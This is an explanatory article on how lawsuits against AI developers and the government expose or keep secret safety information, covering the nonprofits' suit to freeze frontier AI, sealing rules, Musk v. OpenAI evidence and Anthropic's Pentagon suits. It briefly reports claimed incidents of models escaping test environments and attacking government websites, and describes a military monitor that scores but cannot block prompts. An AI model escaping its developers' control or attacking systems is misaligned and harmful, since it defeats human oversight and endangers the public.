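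The nonprofits must also persuade the judge that their claim has a legal basis. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. A judge might consider the harm too speculative or leave the question to elected officials. OpenAI argued for the latter in an earlier federal suit over AI's risks, calling regulation of AI a "political question", according to Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

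The nonprofits can reply that some of the harm has already happened. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they cite incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites.

If the case goes ahead, it could open safety files that no copyright suit would. How many would depend on which parts of the claim survive. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

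- Using AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly. This would make research plans and records of how models help to build their successors relevant.
- Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The companies' long-term plans and training schedules would matter here.
- Releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks. The nonprofits could ask for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and for the internal arguments about releasing it.
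- Releasing systems that hack other people's computers. Incident reports and the logs of the models involved would be relevant.
- Releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits could ask for the results of control tests and for records of past escapes.

California's discovery rules would help the plaintiffs. Federal Rule 26 does not apply in state court, and California allows discovery of material relevant to the "subject matter" of a case, which is broader than the federal standard. Plaintiffs can also start requesting documents before the judge decides whether the claim is valid, although the companies will very likely ask the judge to postpone discovery. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case.

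State attorneys general may obtain the same files more easily, because they can generally enforce consumer-protection laws without having suffered a loss themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. To prove that, Florida would need to compare OpenAI's public statements with the findings of the company's own tests and staff. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

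### How the legal claim determines what comes out

The evidence plaintiffs would seek depends on their claim, as two lawsuits against many of the same developers show. The nonprofits accuse the companies of moving too fast, so they would look for evidence of danger. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. They would ask for the companies' messages to one another and for evidence of what the slowdown cost consumers. They would have much less reason to ask for the results of a bioweapons test, unless the companies defended the agreement on safety grounds.

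The same reasoning applies to the other cases.

| Legal claim | Central question | Information most likely to come out |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (newspapers and authors against OpenAI) | What did OpenAI copy, and did that harm the market for the originals? | Training data and methods; revenue; some of the leaders' motives |
| Trade secrets (xAI against OpenAI) | Did OpenAI obtain and use xAI's secrets? | Training methods, if the claim had survived |
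| Antitrust (X and xAI against OpenAI and Apple; AI users against four developers) | Did the companies make deals that restrict competition? | Contracts and money; leaders' decisions |
| Injury or consumer protection (families and states against OpenAI) | What did OpenAI know about the dangers, and what did it tell users? | Safety-test results; incidents; leaders' decisions |
| Public nuisance (nonprofits against five developers) | Does frontier development threaten the public? | Capability and safety-test results; incidents |

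None of these claims directly concerns the terms on which the government reviews or uses models, but a company could make those terms relevant through its own defense. If OpenAI told a jury that a federal agency had tested a model before its release, the plaintiffs could ask for OpenAI's copy of the testing agreement and for the results the agency sent back.

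## When documents from a lawsuit become public

Even if OpenAI gives plaintiffs those test results, the public may never see them. A protective order can forbid the parties from sharing the results until someone files them in court or uses them at trial.

### Protective orders

The Supreme Court upheld a protective order against a newspaper in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984). Keith Rhinehart, who led a small spiritual group in Washington state, had sued the Seattle Times and another paper for defamation and invasion of privacy. The Times used discovery to demand the names of the group's members and donors. A state judge ordered Rhinehart's side to hand over names but barred the newspapers from publishing them or using them outside the lawsuit.

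According to FIRE's *Seattle Times Co., dba The Seattle Times, et al. v. Rhinehart*, the question was whether the First Amendment gives a newspaper the right to publish, before trial, what it learned in discovery. The Court unanimously held that it does not if a judge had good cause for the order. The Times could get the names only because court rules forced its opponent to provide them, so the court could attach conditions. But the order could not stop the Times from publishing the same names if it learned them from another source.

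The New York Times is in a similar position in its copyright suit against OpenAI. Its lawyers can search 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but its reporters cannot write about them. If a former OpenAI employee leaked a memo to its reporters, they could publish it even if the paper's lawyers had a copy under the protective order.

To show good cause, a party must identify a specific harm that disclosure would cause, and the judge weighs that harm against the public interest (Graves and Farmer, 2013). In practice, the two sides often agree on a broad protective order before they exchange any documents. The order typically lets each side mark its own documents "confidential" or "attorneys' eyes only". The second label keeps documents even from the opposing company's executives, which matters a great deal when one AI developer sues another.

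When a company stamps a document confidential during discovery, the judge usually has not read it, so the stamp reflects only the company's opinion. It does not justify keeping the document secret once someone files it in court. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio put three exhibits in the public file because the only reason given for sealing them was the protective order. It also refused to keep two others sealed because the company that wanted them secret had not shown a compelling interest.

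### Good cause and compelling reasons

The presumption of public access to filed documents comes mainly from common law, which judges have developed case by case. According to the Reporters Committee's *Open Courts Compendium* (2021), the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment gives the public a right to attend criminal trials but has never directly decided whether that right extends to civil cases.

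The Ninth Circuit's rules matter most for AI companies because this federal appeals court covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the court set different standards for sealing different kinds of filings.

| Where the document is | Can the public see it? | What a party must show to keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
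| Exchanged in discovery but not filed | No | Good cause, to stop the other side from sharing it |
| Attached to a minor motion, such as one about the discovery schedule | Yes, unless the judge seals it | Good cause |
| Attached to a motion closely connected to the claims, such as one for summary judgment | Yes, unless the judge seals it | Compelling reasons |
| Admitted as evidence at trial | Yes, unless the judge seals it | Compelling reasons |

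The Ninth Circuit later ruled in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016) that the stricter standard applies if the motion is "more than tangentially related" to the dispute. The party that wants secrecy must then overcome "a strong presumption in favor of access", a phrase that a U.S. District Court (2017) in California quoted from *Kamakana*.

Trade secrets can meet the stricter standard. In *Kamakana*, the court recognized the threatened publication of a trade secret as a compelling reason, according to the law firm Orrick (2018). The Ninth Circuit defines trade secrets more broadly than the Washington appeals court does under FOIA. Its definition covers anything that gives a company an advantage over competitors who do not know it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Enhancing Your IP IQ* (2013) lists prices and royalty rates in a license agreement as examples.

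Judges may also seal information that is not a trade secret if competitors could exploit it. In *Uniloc USA, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases repeated the Supreme Court's view that judges may seal records to protect a party's "competitive standing". Physical danger can also justify sealing. In *Center for Food Safety v. Johanns*, a trial judge sealed the exact locations of crop field trials because vandals might attack the fields and someone might steal trade secrets. An AI company could make the same argument about the layout of a data center or instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards.

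But a company cannot have a document sealed just because it is embarrassing or might lead to more lawsuits, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer (2011). Suppose a memo describes how a safety filter works and adds that three engineers thought the launch was reckless. A judge could black out the description of the filter and leave the engineers' opinion visible.

Courts in New York use a somewhat different test, which depends more on the document's role in the judge's decision. Companies can lose requests to seal documents there too. In July 2025 OpenAI and the newspapers suing it asked Magistrate Judge Wang to seal parts of filings that OpenAI said contained "highly sensitive technological markers", but Wang refused. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that the filings included information related to ChatGPT's training methods.

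When both sides want secrecy, as they did there, neither has a reason to argue for public access, but an outsider can join the case to do so. Jacob Silverman, a technology journalist, joined a case against Twitter solely to ask for the full version of a document that the parent company, X Holdings, had filed with parts blacked out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted his request in its *Order Granting Motion to Intervene and Unseal Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2024). Silverman could ask because the blacked-out version was in the public file. A journalist usually cannot know about a document that the parties exchanged but never filed.

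### How a settlement ends the process

A settlement stops discovery and cancels the trial. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that began in 2024, authors accused Anthropic of copying their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, but that Anthropic had to face trial over the more than seven million pirated books it had downloaded and kept. In September, before the trial due to start that December, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

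Because the case settled, the public never heard Anthropic's leaders explain the downloads to a jury. But a settlement does not make public filings secret again, and Alsup's ruling had already described how the company acquired the books. A judge can also unseal filings after a settlement. In January 2026 the court released thousands of pages, which The Washington Post used to report on "Project Panama", Anthropic's plan to buy, cut up and scan millions of printed books.

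*Bartz* was unusually open for a settled case because the authors sued on behalf of a class, so a judge had to approve the terms and the amount became public. Two companies that settle an ordinary suit can keep the amount secret, and each can require the other to return or destroy the documents it received.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*, from complaint to verdict

*Musk v. OpenAI*, officially *Musk v. Altman*, made far more documents public because the parties did not settle. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, claiming that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman had abandoned the nonprofit's mission in order to make money.

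OpenAI responded in March by publishing some of Musk's old emails on its website to show that he had wanted a for-profit company himself. It did not need a court's permission, because a protective order restricts how a party uses its opponent's documents, not its own. Musk dropped the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court, which Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* dates to August 5. In November he added Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, as a defendant and included more of the founders' emails in his filing. Much of the early correspondence was therefore public before discovery produced anything.

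Musk then asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company while the case continued. She refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial on part of the case. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she did not expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing in discovery because they were relevant to Musk's claims.

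Most of the new material became public in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, lists parts of 2025 depositions of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. The file also included depositions of Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, board members who had voted to fire Altman.

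That same month, Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she found the evidence unclear on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust. A ruling for OpenAI would have prevented live testimony.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required the lawyers to make each day's admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. The court also streamed live audio from May 4, according to its page *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). But Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reports that she closed a key hearing to the public in April.

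Jury selection began on April 27. Musk wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the for-profit conversion OpenAI completed in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

On May 18 the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that they deliberated for less than two hours. The jury's role was only advisory, but *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the case. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar lists as August 5, 2021, November 14, 2021 and August 5, 2022, depending on the claim.

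The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so the trial ended without a finding on whether OpenAI had broken a promise. It still made a great deal of evidence public.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but his prospects look poor. Gonzalez Rogers said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such rulings are rarely open to appeal because the rule is usually clear. No appeals court appears to have ruled.

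### What the documents revealed

The case revealed most about leaders' decisions and motives. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes an email that Brockman and Sutskever sent in September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. They told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans, and told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive.

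Another exhibit is a text exchange from February 2018, around the time Musk left OpenAI's board. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined the board, asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". Musk told her to, and said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

Brockman's private journal became the best-known evidence. In entries from 2017, he considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared public mission.

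The depositions gave some of the reasons for Altman's firing. Sutskever testified that independent board members had asked him to collect screenshots supporting his concerns, and he began his memo to them by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial daily, reported McCauley's testimony that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

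The public also learned much about contracts and money, although most of the information was old. Under an ownership table proposed in September 2017, Musk would have held 51.2 percent of the new company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11 percent each. A 2018 term sheet warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". One figure in the January documents was more recent. Heath reports that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman.

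Current commercial terms were harder to get. Gonzalez Rogers told the parties to negotiate over sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she also postponed deciding whether to black out competitively sensitive parts of a damages expert's deposition. She was much less willing to protect the parties from embarrassment. She rejected most requests to seal material about Musk's personal life and let him black out only one sentence.

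The exhibits contained very little about training data and methods. In 2015 Musk offered OpenAI "insane amounts" of sensor data from Tesla's cars. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In October 2020 Altman told Musk that Microsoft had received its own copy of GPT-3. None of this shows how OpenAI trained a modern model. Musk did not need to prove how OpenAI trained its models, so he had little reason to file evidence about it.

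The evidence on capability and safety tests covered who had approved a release, but not the test results. In October 2015, Altman proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. OpenAI later created a Deployment Safety Board to review models. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports Murati's testimony that Altman was not truthful about whether a new model needed that board's review. The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of releasing it without a safety review and falsely telling colleagues that it did not need one.

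In one clear incident, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model was not very dangerous in itself but that the company needed to set "strong precedents", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). The release was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman. McCauley also described "repeated crisis events", but blamed them on Altman's behavior, not on a model.

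The terms on which government reviews or uses models barely came up. In a July 2017 email, Brockman outlined a path for OpenAI that began with a nonprofit, added a for-profit company in 2018 and ended with "government project (when: ??)". The email shows that a founder had considered government involvement nine years before the trial, but it gives no terms.

OpenAI had discussed its 2025 restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, neither of whom objected to it. Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses mention the talks at trial but not their details or outcome, because nobody from either office would be there to answer questions. She also excluded the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that had investigated Altman's dismissal. Rulings like these keep lawyers from questioning witnesses about a subject in public, but they do not seal documents, and some of the excluded exhibits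 were press releases that were already public.

### How little concerned safety tests or current models

The Verge lists 83 exhibits released in the first three days, from April 29 to May 1. Only six clearly date from after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of those describes a test of a model. The six include two exchanges between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, a 2025 offer to buy OpenAI's assets, and a post in which Musk predicted that Tesla would build AGI.

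Those three days make the evidence look older than it was, because Musk testified first and his part in OpenAI ended early. Later witnesses spoke about 2023 and 2024. Campbell testified that at the end of 2024 OpenAI decided to dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Still, GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, two and a half years before the trial, and OpenAI had replaced it several times since. TechCrunch reports that OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI, and the trial did not force the company to answer.

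The documents are old because the dispute was about past events. Musk had to prove what OpenAI's leaders promised him and when they broke the promise. OpenAI's main defense was that he had waited too long to sue, so its lawyers wanted evidence of what he knew before 2021 and 2022. A test of a 2026 model would not have helped either side answer those questions.

*Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety* (Koenig, 2026) reports that safety was part of Musk's argument and that the parties fought before the trial over how much the jury would hear about it. Musk's expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify that AI poses substantial risks unless there is more research on controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to build AGI anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become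 catastrophic, partly because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Russell gave no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices.

Gonzalez Rogers also excluded social media posts from May 17, 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The date matches that of posts in which Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". She ruled that the excluded posts were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their content is true. Musk could have called their author as a witness. The ruling had little effect on what the public could learn, because the posts were already online.

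### Do the parties' choices distort the record?

Lawyers choose exhibits to win, so a trial record is a biased sample of a company's files and can mislead. For example, the lines from Brockman's journal, read alone, suggest that he was planning to deceive Musk. OpenAI replied on its website in January 2026 that Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively, and published longer passages. Samuel Brunson, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the entries did not fit Musk's legal theory well, because nonprofits may own profitable companies. He thought Musk would need an explicit promise that OpenAI would never create one.

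The usual reply is that the other side corrects the bias, and in this case it often did. Musk presented himself as the nonprofit's defender, but one exhibit was his own September 2017 text: "We should get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reports that three days of questioning cast some doubt on his account of a simple betrayal.

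Cross-examination brought out facts unfavorable to the side that called the witness. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified about donations. According to Lopatto (2026), the court then saw an email in which Birchall wrote that Musk had paused funding until Brockman and Sutskever "came to terms on the right path moving forward". OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell, a witness for Musk, to say that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's company xAI. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified for Musk that OpenAI's charity had given up too much to investors. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the charity's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion.

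Lawyers' mistakes can also let in more evidence. On April 30, Musk's team failed to object to a document during his cross-examination. That opened the way to evidence about his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026).

This is a good defense of the record on the subjects the two sides disputed. Anyone who wants to know why the founders fell out in 2017 can read strong evidence from both sides. The evidence did not settle everything. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" and described a contest over whom to believe. But readers can use the conflicting evidence to decide that for themselves.

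Cross-examination can correct a misleading exhibit, but it does not bring out documents that both sides prefer to leave in their files. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their cases, and Microsoft had eight, so time spent on one subject left less for others. Musk had a reason to show that OpenAI neglected safety in 2023, but less reason to start a detailed comparison of current safety tests, since OpenAI would have asked about xAI's. OpenAI did not want to discuss its unpublished tests either. Outsiders cannot tell how much was left out, because they do not know what else the parties exchanged.

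### Brockman's journal in a second lawsuit

Once part of a document is public, plaintiffs in other lawsuits can learn that it exists and demand the rest. The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement did this with Brockman's journal. On January 30, 2026, one of their law firms, Susman Godfrey (2026), asked Magistrate Judge Wang to order OpenAI to search the journal and produce the relevant parts.

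The firm argued that Brockman's remarks about money showed that OpenAI had copied books and articles for commercial purposes, which counts against a fair use defense. It also complained that OpenAI had never searched the journal for the copyright case, although OpenAI had already produced at least some of the journal for Musk. OpenAI called the request a "severe invasion of privacy" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Rips Bid For Exec's Personal Journal In IP Litigation*). Wang granted it in March.

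The privacy objection deserved some weight, since a journal may contain matters unrelated to work. But the plaintiffs had asked only for the relevant parts, and Brockman had used the journal to think through decisions about the company. In *The OpenAI trial and the end of 'informal' communications* (2026), the litigator James Rubinowitz called the journal the most important evidence in Musk's case. Disclosure may do greater harm if it leads other AI executives to avoid keeping journals, because future lawsuits would then reveal less about why they acted as they did.

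The copyright plaintiffs also wanted testimony from Musk's case. After the verdict, Wang ordered OpenAI to give them four deposition transcripts, including those of Altman, Brockman and Nadella. OpenAI handed over the transcripts without the exhibits the witnesses had discussed. Wang rebuked the company and threatened a penalty of $100 a day, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports. The plaintiffs can now read more of this testimony than the public, which has seen only the parts someone filed or played in court.

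## Lawsuits against the government and its contractors

Musk's lawyers could question OpenAI's leaders under oath because a private company has no general immunity from suit. Someone who sues a federal agency over its use of AI may never get to question its officials, because the government can get many cases dismissed before discovery. The government can also keep evidence out of lawsuits between private parties.

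### Sovereign immunity

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has given that consent in several statutes, each with limits. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people seek money for injuries caused by federal employees' negligence, but it excludes claims about a "discretionary function", which roughly means a policy judgment.

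The Supreme Court set out the test for this exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. Judges ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves policy considerations. The Court let the family sue over their claim that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data required by the rules, because officials have no discretion to ignore a binding rule.

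If a federal AI laboratory released a model that disabled a hospital's network, a claim that the director released it too early would probably fail, because weighing speed against safety is a policy judgment. The lawsuit would have a better chance if it claimed that staff skipped a mandatory test. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to make its tests recommended instead of mandatory.

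The government usually raises the exception at the start of a case, and the judge may then allow only the discovery needed to decide whether it applies. Occasionally the evidence comes out before a court applies the exception. In *Allen v. United States*, people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada got a full trial, and in 1984 the judge found the government liable to some of them. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1987 because of the exception, but evidence about how officials monitored fallout and what they told residents had already come out at the public trial.

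### The administrative record

Someone who wants a court to cancel a government decision, rather than award money, usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency considered in making the decision. The agency compiles this record and usually leaves out internal deliberations. The plaintiff normally cannot take depositions or demand other documents.

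This limit exists because the judge is supposed to review the agency's decision, not make a new one. But an agency can write down a respectable reason and leave the real one out of the file, so courts allow evidence from outside the record if the plaintiff makes a strong showing of bad faith.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask people on the census whether they were citizens. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said the question would help enforce voting rights law. Evidence from an expanded record and from discovery showed that he had wanted the question for months before he got the Justice Department to request it. The Supreme Court found that his stated reason was contrived. But even in that case, the Court had blocked the plaintiffs from deposing Ross.

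### When a contractor can use the government's protection

A government contractor does not automatically share the government's immunity, but it may have a defense of its own. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose from the crash of a Marine helicopter into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot survived the impact but drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward and the water held it shut. His father sued the manufacturer.

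The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a design is a discretionary function, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government.

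An AI developer would struggle to meet the first condition. Nobody can specify a model's behavior as precisely as the hinge of a hatch, and a company that sells the Pentagon its ordinary chatbot probably didn't build it to a government design. The defense would fit better if the company had trained the model to meet a contractual limit on refusals.

*Boyle* protects a contractor from liability but does not make its documents secret. Because the contractor must prove all three conditions, the plaintiff can demand the specifications, the test results and the warnings. In an AI case, these could be among the most informative documents in the developer's files. The contractor would need the government's help to keep them out of court.

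### How the state secrets privilege works

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the procedure for claiming it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

1. The head of the department that controls the information formally claims the privilege, after personally considering the matter. A company cannot claim it, but the government can join a private lawsuit to do so.
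2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would reveal something that should stay secret for national security reasons. The judge usually relies on a sworn statement from the department, sometimes with a classified version that the other side cannot read.
3. The judge decides how closely to examine the claim. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more the government must explain. The judge may read the evidence in private, but should not insist on it if the explanation is sufficient.
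4. If the claim is valid, the evidence stays out, however badly the plaintiff needs it. The judge then decides whether the case can continue.

The mildest outcome is that the case continues without the secret evidence. In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, three Iraqis sued a contractor that had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison. The government kept the identities of several interrogators secret, but the case still went to trial, and in 2024 a jury awarded the men $42 million.

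A judge may instead dismiss a claim because the plaintiff cannot prove it without the secret evidence, because the defendant needs that evidence to present a valid defense, or because a trial would risk accidentally revealing the evidence.

Finally, courts bar some suits outright because their whole subject is secret. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim for the wages of a man who said President Lincoln had hired him as a spy. The judge does not examine individual documents in such a case, because the lawsuit itself would reveal the secret agreement.

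### Did the accident report in *Reynolds* contain secrets?

*Reynolds* began when a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian observers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show the report even to the judge, who then treated the Air Force's negligence as proved. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without reading the report, and the widows settled.

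The Air Force later declassified the report, and a victim's daughter found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields meant to prevent such fires, but did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had lied to hide its negligence.

In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs. It held that the Air Force's claim could reasonably be read as covering technical details of the B-29 and its mission, as well as the equipment. This is a fair argument against a finding of fraud, since details that looked harmless in 2000 might have interested the Soviet Union in 1950, but it is a much weaker argument for withholding the whole report. A judge who had read the report could have given the widows the passages about the heat shields and kept the rest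 secret.

### Private companies and secret programs

In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the state secrets privilege ended a suit against a private company. Five men accused Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, of planning flights on which the CIA took them to countries where interrogators tortured them. The government joined the case and claimed the privilege before Jeppesen had answered the complaint. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit, six to five. The majority accepted that some of the facts were public, but thought any attempt to defend the case would risk exposing others that were still secret.

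An AI company that ran a model for the CIA could benefit in the same way. If the model wrongly identified someone as a terrorist, that person might have no way to sue either the agency or the company.

The privilege can also hurt contractors. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft that was late and over budget, and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors replied that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth technology that they needed, but the government claimed the privilege over that knowledge. The Supreme Court held that if secrecy prevents a court from deciding a plausible defense, neither side can recover from the other. If the Pentagon and an AI developer disagreed over why a classified model had failed, a judge might similarly refuse to order either side to pay, and the public would not learn who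 was to blame.

Two decisions in March 2022 strengthened the privilege further. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo detainee wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already described the prison. The Supreme Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm the prison's location, and that confirmation by the contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA. The government could therefore prevent an AI company's engineer from testifying about a secret military test that newspapers had already reported.

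In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men accused the FBI of spying on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute lets judges review certain evidence in private, and a lower court had ruled that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but did not decide when secrecy justifies dismissing a whole case.

The privilege differs from Exemption 1 of FOIA, which covers classified information. When an agency withholds a document under Exemption 1, the requester loses only the document. The privilege removes evidence from a lawsuit, so an injured person may lose the case as well. If an Exemption 1 claim fails and no other exemption applies, anyone can have the record, whereas evidence from a failed privilege claim goes to the opposing party, perhaps under a protective order.

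### Anthropic's two suits against the Pentagon

Anthropic's suits over its designation as a supply-chain risk produced much more information than these precedents would suggest. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

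On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. He made the designation under two statutes on March 3, and Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9.

One suit, about the procurement law section 3252, went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who was also handling xAI's trade-secret case. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the other had to start in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act sends challenges there. An appeals court does not hold trials or question witnesses.

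Anthropic did not initially know the government's full reasons. It told the appeals court that it received one "Determination", dated March 3, only on March 19, ten days after it sued (Anthropic, 2026).

### What became public about military use of Claude

The government filed the entire administrative record for the San Francisco case on the public docket. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote it three days after Hegseth's announcement, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. In it, he warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

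The record also included three months of emails in which Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged contract language. A FOIA requester would probably have had trouble getting the emails, because the Pentagon could have claimed Exemption 4 for a company's confidential negotiations.

Messages from other agencies showed how widely the government was using Claude. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used the company's models.

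The best technical information came from Anthropic's sworn declarations. Military users have a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, whose usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic also cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

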